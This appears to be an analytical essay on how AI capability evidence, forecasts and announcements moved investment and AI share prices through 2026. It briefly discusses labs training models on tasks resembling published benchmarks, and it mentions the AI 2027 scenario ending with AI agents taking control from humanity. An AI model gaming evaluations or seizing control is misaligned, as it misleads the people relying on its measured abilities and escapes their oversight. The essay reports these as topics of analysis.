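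The unit of measurement can also make progress look more valuable than it is. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* observes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 scored 70%, yet Opus's estimated horizon was about twice as long. This relationship has some empirical basis, because METR's tasks vary hugely in length and models do tend to fail more often on longer ones. A METR employee replied that several other curves also produce an exponential trend. But that doesn't show whether revenue should follow the five-point rise in the score or the doubling of the horizon.

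After reanalysing METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian conclude that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecast that assigns the same increase in revenue to every doubling wouldn't account for this difference. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

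**Training for the test** is a risk even if nobody intends to cheat. METR's researchers have published descriptions of many of the tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* notes that the tasks in the crucial range were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. A lab could pay a contractor to produce similar exercises, much as companies have tuned models for public leaderboards. Labs also have commercial reasons to train models in these skills. The gains may be real but not extend to the work a revenue forecast is based on.

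### Whether to publish such evidence

Opponents of publishing capability evidence argue that it attracts money for compute, which speeds the arrival of dangerous systems. A public ranking may also make labs race. The *New York Times* profile reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest time horizon, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars hoping to continue the trend. It doesn't show how much they would have spent without the chart. The building boom began in 2024, before METR published the chart, though the biggest increases in spending came afterwards.

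Even a small change in investors' beliefs could matter. In Wachter and Wachter's formula for how much capital AI companies want, raising the probability of a large jump in productivity from 50% to 55% increases desired capital by about 5%, which is tens of billions of dollars for an industry this size. Opponents of publication would have to show that it changed investors' beliefs by something like five percentage points, that the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and that the added danger outweighed the benefit of being better prepared.

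Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that sharing information about AI capabilities does more good than harm. He reasoned that people inside the industry already know much of it, that surprise is more dangerous than gradual understanding, and that good policy depends on the facts.

The argument about insiders is strongest for the labs and their largest backers, such as Microsoft, which may see models before the public does. It is weaker for ordinary shareholders and bond buyers, who can't try unreleased models but now finance more of the construction.

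The investment rush that followed ChatGPT partly supports the argument about surprise. If people had understood the technology earlier, investment might have risen sooner but less suddenly. Publishing measurements doesn't prevent surprises, though. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast its writer made while knowing the METR trend well, which put the horizon at 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months from then on, it would pass 70 hours by the end of the year.

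According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart also helped start the campaign to slow AI down, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Advocates of publishing would still have to show that governments acted differently as a result, and soon enough to reduce the danger.

New evidence can also discourage investment. METR's finding that developers were slower when using AI tools encouraged sceptics, and the internal figures from OpenAI and Google make the commercial outlook seem weaker than the time-horizon trend does. If independent evaluators stopped publishing, investors would depend more on results from the companies, which have reason to choose flattering ones.

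The case for secrecy is stronger when the evidence would help a rival copy a method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". Yet in the filing for its share sale that same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. Investors could not see most of the evidence they would need to judge that warning. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants labs to compete to publish more.

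Confidential briefings could inform governments without attracting investors, but outsiders would find it much harder to correct mistakes. Nguyen and Fithian could reanalyse the time horizons only because METR had published its data.

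## Forecasts, essays and product announcements that investors acted on

Investors have also acted on documents supported by much less evidence than METR's chart, including an essay that extended trend lines, a survey of a few dozen companies and a fictional memo dated 2028.

### An essay and the fund that followed

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on where AI was heading. In its first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he argued that by 2027 AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. He estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were worth another threefold, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. His headline figure was 100,000-fold, which requires compute to grow 1,000-fold. He thought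 a 100-fold increase in compute was very likely and a 1,000-fold increase was plausible.

The next step in Aschenbrenner's argument is much weaker. He compared GPT-2's abilities to a preschooler's and GPT-4's to a smart high-schooler's, and argued that a similar increase in compute and efficiency should bring another jump of the same size. Scaling laws forecast how well a model will predict text, but nobody has a formula for converting that into years of schooling. He also correctly expected large gains from giving models tools and letting them work as agents, but he couldn't measure those gains on the same scale as compute and efficiency.

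A later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, expresses the trend in dollars. A cluster here is a group of chips that can train a single model.

| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Its power, gigawatts | Worldwide AI investment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | billions of dollars | 0.1 | about $150 billion |
| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 | about $500 billion |
| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 | about $2 trillion |
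| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 | about $8 trillion |

The investment forecast for 2026 was, if anything, too low. The five largest builders plan to spend $810–835 billion, and if about three quarters of that goes to AI, they alone will spend more than $600 billion on it. The revenue forecast was too high. Aschenbrenner suggested that one big technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. He got that date by "very naively" extending the growth of OpenAI's revenue, which had doubled to $2 billion in six months. If it had kept doubling at exactly that rate, it would have reached $100 billion only at the end of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined $100 billion in July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

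The essay cited Britain's railways in the 1840s and the telecom networks of the late 1990s as evidence that such spending was possible. Both are fair precedents for how much an economy can build, but many of the people who invested in them lost money.

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, at about the same time as the essay, so he stood to gain if readers believed him. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) mentioned his investment firm and warned of "lots of speculation and projection". The first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The essay probably wasn't the only reason Patrick Collison and Friedman invested, since Collison had reportedly met Aschenbrenner in 2021 and Friedman had got to know him in 2023 (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old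 former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*).

An AI governance expert told Goldman that the essay did a good job of packaging what was already common wisdom inside the labs. That may explain why outsiders found it useful. Investors could read the published scaling laws for themselves, but they had less idea how many of the people building the models expected the trend to continue.

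Some investors then began to follow Aschenbrenner himself rather than his argument. When technology shares fell after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, his fund bought. Another large technology fund reportedly decided not to sell after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." This account comes from Graham Duncan, who has some interest in promoting Aschenbrenner's fund because he invests in it and advises it. If it is accurate, it is an unusually clear case of one professional investor copying another. Aschenbrenner's fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025.

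### What the filings showed

American rules require large investment managers to list their US-listed holdings every quarter, and many people studied Aschenbrenner's lists for ideas. These lists can make his fund's bet on AI look larger than it was. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) gives a total of $13.68 billion for the end of March 2026, but $8.46 billion of that, about 62%, was put options on AI chip companies. A put option gains value when a share falls, so these were either a bet against chip makers or protection against a fall in their shares. The filing also counts the value of the shares an option covers, not what the fund paid for the option.

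The lists also leave out shares listed abroad, private companies, short sales and loans. By July the loans were the most important omission. On some bets the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). An investor who puts in $1 and borrows $3 holds $4 of shares, so a 25% fall wipes out the investor's own dollar. In July traders grew anxious about AI spending without clear returns, and some memory-chip shares fell 30%. Rivals worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run in his letter to investors, which Sen and Saini (2026) saw.

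On 30 July the investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below their market price. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) explains that many of the affected shares then rallied because a forced seller had left the market. Part of July's fall in AI shares therefore came from one fund's debts and would have been a poor guide to investors' views of the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that the trading firm Jane Street also lost money in the affair and had to describe those losses while it was trying to refinance billions of dollars of debt.

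In its latest known results, the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. These figures imply a gain of about 440% in the first half of the year. Most of the fund's growth seems to have come from these gains, since it had raised only $1.76 billion from 93 investors by March, according to kiankyars (2026), a blogger who went through its filings. Reports of its peak size range from more than $20 billion to $45 billion, perhaps because some count borrowed money. It had about $10 billion left after the sale.

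*Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) describes a much bigger drop, but that drop mostly reflects the sale to Citadel and is not the fund's loss. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, the fund's largest listed holding at the end of September was a stake of over $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out AI computing. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October. If the fund kept the whole stake, it lost about $255 million on it that month, but the filing can't show whether it did.

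In a letter of more than 160 pages dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. He had stopped borrowing and was temporarily not accepting new money. But he has already talked to banks and investors about borrowing again, and may raise more capital in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

### A scenario without a fund

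*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, drew a lot of attention, but financial records show little sign of its influence. It describes the next few years month by month, ending with AI agents that can take control from humanity. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already had a forecasting record that readers could check. He wrote the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021 and later reviewed it in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

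An event study could not isolate the effect of *AI 2027* on share prices. The scenario came out on 3 April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell by almost 5% because President Trump had announced sweeping tariffs the evening before. It also gave investors less guidance than Aschenbrenner's essay, which predicted that chip makers, data-centre builders and power companies would receive trillions of dollars. A reader who fully accepted *AI 2027* might have bought the same shares, but would also have had reason to doubt that people would survive long enough to benefit from the profits.

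The scenario's accuracy is also hard to score because the scenario depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can observe directly. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a co-author of the scenario said that the team had since changed their minds about how large this speed-up already was in April 2025. Much of the apparent miss by early 2026 therefore came from a wrong starting point, so it is weaker evidence about whether the predicted growth had happened.

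### The 95% that failed

The most influential bad news in 2025 came from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. According to its report *The GenAI Divide* (2025), companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI and "95% of organizations are getting zero return".

The meaning of the other 5% varies across passages and news stories. A sentence quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) describes it as the share of "integrated AI pilots" that were extracting millions in value. The story by Estrada (2025) that spread the finding describes it as the share of pilot programmes that achieved rapid revenue growth. A company whose pilot saved it $200,000 a year would fit neither description, although its return was not zero.

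The 95% figure appears to come from a count of how far organisations had got with task-specific AI tools. About 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the 95% had never run one. MIT NANDA found that about 40% of organisations succeeded with general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

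The sample was small and far from random. The researchers reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, according to PPC Land. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three, and even in a random sample of that size, three successes would be consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 1% to 16%. The leaders surveyed also may not have known how a project affected their company's profits, and a pilot that started a few months earlier may not have had time to affect them.

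The report also contained evidence for the opposite conclusion about demand. Workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, often without permission, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. Fortune (2025) covered this finding in a separate story a day later. An investor in AI labs might have taken the gap as a sign of a large market that companies were not yet set up to pay for.

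Estrada's story appeared on Monday 18 August 2025. The next day the Nasdaq Composite fell about 1.5%, Nvidia 3.5% and the data-analysis company Palantir 9%. Many commentators blamed the report. But a few days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were nervous about a speech the head of the Federal Reserve was due to give on Friday. Shares jumped when the Fed head hinted at lower interest rates, and the Nasdaq ended the week only about 0.6% down. The report may have given people a reason to sell shares that had risen steeply. Any effect it had on construction is not visible in the figures for 2026.

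### February 2026

The NANDA report suggested that AI did not work well enough, but six months later investors sold shares because they thought it might work so well that other companies would lose their customers. Cowork, an Anthropic agent that carries out office tasks on a user's computer, set off the selling. On 30 January Anthropic released plugins for it, including one for legal work such as reviewing contracts.

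| Date in February 2026 | News | Approximate change in share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 | The Cowork plugins, released the Friday before | Thomson Reuters −16%, LegalZoom −20% |
| Monday 9 and Tuesday 10 | New AI tools for buying insurance and planning taxes | Insurance brokers fell, then wealth managers |
| Thursday 12 | Claims about freight software from Algorhythm, a tiny company that used to sell karaoke machines | The freight broker C.H. Robinson −15% |
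| Monday 23 | Citrini Research's scenario, published on Sunday, and an Anthropic post about old software | IBM −13%, American Express and DoorDash −7% |
| Tuesday 24 | Anthropic presented more plugins, with established software companies as partners | Thomson Reuters +11% |

The plugins contained little new technology. They were mostly written instructions and connections to other software, for an agent that people could already use. A plugin that reviews contracts doesn't come with the huge legal database that Thomson Reuters sells to law firms. But Anthropic had shown for the first time that it would sell products for particular professions, as well as supply models to the companies that already served those professions.

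A small cut in expected long-term growth could justify a large fall in a company's share price. Suppose investors want a 9% return and expect a company's profits to grow 5% a year forever. Its shares are then worth 25 times next year's profit. If investors lower the expected growth to 4.2%, the shares are worth about 21 times next year's profit, a drop of roughly 17%. Software companies have high valuations because investors expect them to keep their customers for decades, so modest doubts about the distant future can lower their share prices a lot. The fall in freight brokers' shares is harder to defend, because it followed claims that few people could have had time to check.

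Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 22 February. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. In the story, companies replace office workers with AI, and those workers spend less. Companies that lose sales as a result cut costs by buying more AI, and the cycle repeats. Software companies and highly paid homeowners then struggle to repay their loans. The authors called it a scenario, not a prediction.

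Several of the companies it named fell the next day, although it contained no new data about AI and so, on the simplest theory of rational learning, should not have moved prices. Its argument that AI could lead to defaults on loans to software companies may have been new to many shareholders. But the speed of the reaction fits better with traders guessing how others would respond to a widely read story. Tariffs were also in the news, since the Supreme Court had struck down many of them on the previous Friday and Trump had announced replacements over the weekend.

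The fall in IBM's share price is the clearest case of investors reacting to something already known. Anthropic had written that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 still used on many of IBM's large computers. Programmers already knew that AI could do this, and IBM had been selling an AI tool for translating COBOL since 2023.

The rebound on 24 February was only partial. A share that falls from $100 by 16% and then rises by 11% stands at about $93, ignoring any price changes on the days in between. The rise also does not prove that the earlier sellers were wrong, because it came with news that made Thomson Reuters look more like Anthropic's partner than its victim.

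In the weeks after ChatGPT's release, companies whose workers could use AI most gained on the stock market. In February 2026, investors sold off shares in many companies of the same kind. They had apparently shifted their attention from which companies' costs AI would cut to which companies would lose customers to it.

### Who was right, and who got the money

Todd compared forecasts from various groups with 18 months of actual AI progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

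Some forecasts were far too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that before August. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the top score had reached 94% by September.

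Forecasters look more accurate over a shorter period. Epoch AI checked a survey of predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. It was 40% for FrontierMath, where the result was 40.7%, and 60% for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6%. It was much less accurate for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where it was 20 points too low. The survey's respondents probably follow AI benchmarks closely, which would also help explain why they did better than Todd's superforecasters.

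Eighteen months of unusually fast progress is also an easy test for optimists, because someone who always predicts rapid change will do well in such a period whether or not they understand the technology. The executives who promised fleets of robotaxis by 2020 had much the same attitude and were wrong by years.

Company leaders raised by far the most money, but the apparent link between accuracy and funding doesn't show that investors rewarded accuracy, because investors had to decide before they could know whose forecasts were accurate. The leaders had other advantages, such as growing revenue and private demonstrations. They can also help bring about what they forecast. A chief executive who persuades investors that a much better model is a year away can use their money to buy the compute to train it, which a superforecaster can't.

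Aschenbrenner's case is the best test of whether a good forecast is enough, because he had no product to sell. He was broadly right about how fast AI spending would grow, and his fund still nearly failed. Todd allows for a delay of up to a year, which could be too long for an investor who has borrowed. If investors want 20% a year, delaying the same profits by 12 months makes a share worth 17% less. An investor who had bought it with their own money could wait, but one who had borrowed $3 for every $1 of their own would have lost two thirds of their capital, and their bank might not let them hold the share until the forecast came true.

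## Autumn 2026: record results and falling AI shares

According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. Nvidia's shares reached a record high the same day. Over the next six weeks, AI produced an even more famous result, yet Nvidia lost almost half its value. If evidence of capability were the main driver of investment in AI, share prices should have done better.

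### Two months of results and prices

Most of the market figures below come from Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026), AP's *US stocks surge after Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia’s CEO* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The model rankings come from Artificial Analysis, the firm that produces the Intelligence Index.

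| Date, 2026 | Capability results | Market events |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Nvidia reaches a record high |
| 14–15 October | – | Gartner warns about AI spending, and cloud shares fall |
| Late October | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first | Four largest builders plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 |
| 5 November | – | Data-centre shares plunge two days after the US midterm elections |
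| 9–13 November | – | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
| 19 November | – | Anthropic's shares, sold at $83, begin trading |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Nasdaq Composite −5.3%, Nvidia −14%, Anthropic −8.5% |
| 23 November | Proofs that VP ≠ VNP | Huang returns; Nasdaq +6.5%, Nvidia +31.5% |
| 24 November | – | AI shares fall again, and Anthropic drops below $83 |
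| By end of November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 ranks second | OpenAI's revenue is about the same as in September |
| 4 December | – | Nasdaq −2.4%, Nvidia −7.8% |

From 6 October to 20 November, Nvidia fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6%. The Nasdaq then recovered some of its loss, and even after the fall on 4 December it was about 12% below its 6 October level.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with the company's Claude models. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem and concerns which calculations need impossibly many steps. In a later November post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November.

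The Riemann news was public before the stock market closed on Friday 20 November, so traders could respond that day. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, had written about it by 1:29 p.m. New York time, two and a half hours before the close, although some accounts say the news came out just after the close. Minutes later, a commenter on that post wrote that Anthropic's shares had fallen 12–14% that day. They finished the day down 8.5%. If the commenter was right, the shares rose by 4–6% over the afternoon, but one blog comment is weak evidence, and the rise may have had nothing to do with the proof.

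Monday is more informative, because everyone had heard the news by then. The Nasdaq rose 6.5% that day, but Anthropic seems to have gained less. KTBB's *Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks get back to tumbling* (2026) reports that an 11% fall on Tuesday morning took Anthropic's shares below $83, so they can't have closed much above $93 on Monday, a gain of about 5% at most. If the proofs had driven Monday's rally, Anthropic should have been among the biggest winners, because its models produced them.

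These prices show that the proofs mattered much less to investors than the other news of those weeks, but they don't rule out some effect. Anthropic had been listed for only a few days, and its shares were moving by 8% or more in a day, so an extra 3% from the Riemann proof would have been impossible to detect.

### What pushed the shares down

**Doubts about revenue** came first. On 14 October, Gartner published an estimate that spending on AI infrastructure through 2030 would be about twice the related revenue. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) links the next day's selling to this estimate and to a downgrade by Barclays.

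News reports on 4 December put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Xinhua links the shortfall to a muted response to GPT-6.2. The model ranked second in the world but had evidently not brought in enough new business. Shares in Oracle, which supplies much of OpenAI's computing, fell to their lowest price in more than three years. Most shares outside technology held up better, which suggests that investors were worried about AI rather than the economy as a whole. But there was also bad news about Nvidia that day, so OpenAI's revenue shortfall can't fully explain the falls in share prices.

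Good news about revenue also moved share prices. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier, to $3.66 billion, and its shares gained 30.8% in a week, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026). The results lifted shares of other AI cloud companies and Nvidia. That autumn, no test score or proof affected share prices as clearly.

**Tighter credit** had been a problem since at least September, when AI-related debt issuance was about a fifth of its June level. The yield on ten-year Treasuries reached 5.08% on 3 December, and traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week. Expensive credit is a good explanation for a long decline, especially at companies that borrow heavily, but not for the sudden swings. Between 20 and 23 November the ten-year yield went from 4.92% to 4.93% while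 the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. On 4 December yields fell, which should have helped shares. However, Treasury yields don't include the extra interest that lenders demand from a risky data-centre company, and that extra interest can change much faster.

**Limits on building** became a bigger worry after the midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won control of Congress and, according to Bomey, voters overwhelmingly backed moratoriums on data centres. Data-centre shares fell sharply that Thursday, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), and President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, call his explanation a rewriting of history, because AI shares had already fallen sharply in October over doubts about revenue.

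The election can't have started the decline, but it could still have made it worse. A moratorium should hurt companies that sell chips and building equipment more than those that own finished data centres, since a limit on new supply lets owners charge higher rents. CoreWeave's strong week after the election fits this, but its results came out that same week and could also explain it.

Nvidia's own troubles help explain why the fall was so steep in mid-November. Deutscher (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* that Huang resigned over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation for allegedly violating export controls. On 20 November, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. Members of both parties in Congress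 were also considering tighter export controls, which could reduce sales at Nvidia and its competitor AMD.

At first, investors seem to have treated the scandal as a problem for Nvidia alone. Other chip makers rose in the early days of Nvidia's fall because they might win some of its customers, according to AP's *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026). By 16 November they were falling too. In the week that ended on 20 November, Nvidia lost nearly 23%, and Caterpillar, whose equipment is used to build data centres, lost 15%, a drop that export controls on chips can hardly explain.

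Nvidia's problems are linked to everyone else's partly because it has helped to finance its customers. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Dow Jones that investors feared Nvidia would stop backing cloud start-ups (2026, Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount*). Wood thought "the most speculative part of the demand for compute" would disappear if it did.

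The market's reaction to Huang's return supports this explanation. On 23 November, Nvidia rose 31.5%, CoreWeave 22.3% and Caterpillar 7.2%, and the S&P 500 recovered just over half of the previous week's loss. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, calculates that about a quarter of Nvidia's market value that day was added after the announcement. Part of that gain had causes other than investors' judgment of Huang's ability. Futures prices were already rising before the announcement, and Trump said the administration had assured Nvidia that Huang posed no national-security concern, which suggested to investors that the government was less likely to intervene.

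Nvidia had already fallen by about a third before the week of 16 November, and much of the rebound faded within days. Its leadership crisis therefore explains the sharp swings better than it explains the decline from October to December. Doubts about revenue combined with expensive credit seem the most convincing cause of that decline, with politics adding to both.

### Why the Riemann proof did not rescue the market

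Almost nobody expected the proof, so investors had not already priced it in. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Metaculus forecasters expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. They may have been slow to update, but the proof could still have been a large surprise even if they had forecast 2030.

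Part of the advance was already public, however, because one of OpenAI's October manuscripts had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. Aaronson writes that this version had most of the same consequences for number theory. An investor who understood the October results would have learned less from the November proof than the headlines implied.

In a betting market on whether someone will resolve P versus NP before 2028, the probability rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, but it shows that traders had heard the news and responded strongly where the payoff depended directly on AI's mathematical ability. The comparison with the stock market is rough, because betting markets are small and attract different people. Still, it suggests that the results did not lift AI shares because stock investors did not connect this ability to profit.

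Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, makes this argument in detail in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He calls the result amazing but gives three reasons to doubt it will carry over to ordinary work. First, an exceptional mathematician guided the models for months. Second, the work relied on Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing for it. Third, few other fields have anything like Lean, because nobody can formally verify a business plan or a diagnosis. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was remarkable but led to little outside chess.

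Marcus also quotes Sebastien Krier of Google DeepMind, who said that solving an old problem in pure mathematics "does not immediately widen Anthropic's operating margins". On this view, investors understood the proof correctly and had no reason to push share prices up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, disagrees about how far the methods will carry over. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that they should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Software is largely testable, and companies already pay a lot for help with it. Alpöge also gives the models more credit than Marcus does. Alpöge chose the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

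Marcus better explains the share prices over a few weeks. The proof didn't give any customer a new product, and any benefit to Anthropic's revenue would take months to appear even if Yudkowsky is right. The share prices are poor evidence for either man's view on whether the methods will spread to profitable work in the longer term.

Yudkowsky's view, like *AI 2027*, isn't clearly a reason to buy AI shares. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has enriched a million tons of uranium, and fears the same process could lead to human extinction. An investor who agreed might also expect strict regulation.

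### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic raised more than $93 billion in its listing, more than any company before it and up from $65 billion in its largest private round. It listed during one of the worst weeks for American shares since 2008, while investors were selling shares in its suppliers.

The shares jumped to $115.10 shortly after trading began, then fell to $88.91 by the end of the next day. That left anyone who bought at the peak down 23%, though buyers in the original sale were still up 7%. The shares later fell below the original sale price of $83. Anthropic kept the $83 a share it had raised, before fees, but the drop could make the next sale harder for both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is preparing for a possible listing in 2027.

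It is hard to say how much evidence of AI capability helped to sell the shares. Anthropic had told investors in its filing that AI might soon dramatically speed up its own research, and investors knew its models well, but they didn't know about the Riemann proof. By Alpöge's timeline, the work was finished on 16 November, three days before trading began, and was announced the day after trading began. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing $900.9 billion of spending commitments, about half of them due within five years. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told clients that Anthropic's revenue would have to grow much faster over the next two years to justify the price.

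### Construction after the fall

The biggest builders had not visibly changed their spending plans by early December. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta issued their latest spending guidance in late October, after AI shares had begun to fall but before the worst of the decline. Nvidia raised its 2027 revenue forecast in mid-November, citing very strong demand. Wood said investors were selling because they feared that spending had peaked, without compelling evidence that it had.

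Suppliers reported shortages. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said the company was "largely sold out through 2027", and prices for its older chips rose 30–50% in one quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its graphics processors in use, according to Thoelcke's figures. The memory-chip maker Micron had sold three-quarters of its 2027 output, and its chief executive expected the shortage to worsen.

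Higher prices for old chips are better evidence of scarcity than an executive's description of the order book. But slow construction can cause scarcity as well as growing demand can. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity had fallen behind schedule, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). That is nearly seven times what Oracle delivered to customers in its latest reported quarter. Delays on this scale would push up the price of existing capacity even if demand stopped growing. A sold-out supplier also depends on its customers being able to pay, and some of those customers are start-ups that need new funding.

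Analysts cut their forecasts. SemiAnalysis lowered its estimate of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, partly because of the delays and partly because frontier labs were adding revenue more slowly and finance had become harder to get. Bloomberg Intelligence made a larger revision in December. The Taiwanese news report *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026) gives the main figures.

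| Bloomberg Intelligence forecast | Change |
|---|---|
| Neoclouds' capital expenditure, 2027–2030 | From $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion (−40%) |
| Microsoft's data-centre spending | −11% |
| Amazon's spending | −2% |

中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026) lists CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Iren among the neoclouds affected. The larger cuts at neoclouds fit the credit explanation well, because neoclouds depend on borrowed money, while Amazon can pay for much of its construction with money from its own business. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts also blamed construction problems and permits, and linked the smaller cuts at Microsoft and Amazon partly to stricter policy on data centres after the midterms.

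Even the reduced forecast averages $189 billion a year, about five times Wachter and Wachter's estimate of 2025 spending by xAI and four neoclouds, though the forecast covers a different group of companies. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the combined spending of neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow by about 40% in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028. If spending by the five largest builders grew at those rates from about $820 billion in 2026, it would reach roughly $1.15 trillion in 2027 and $1.24 trillion in 2028.

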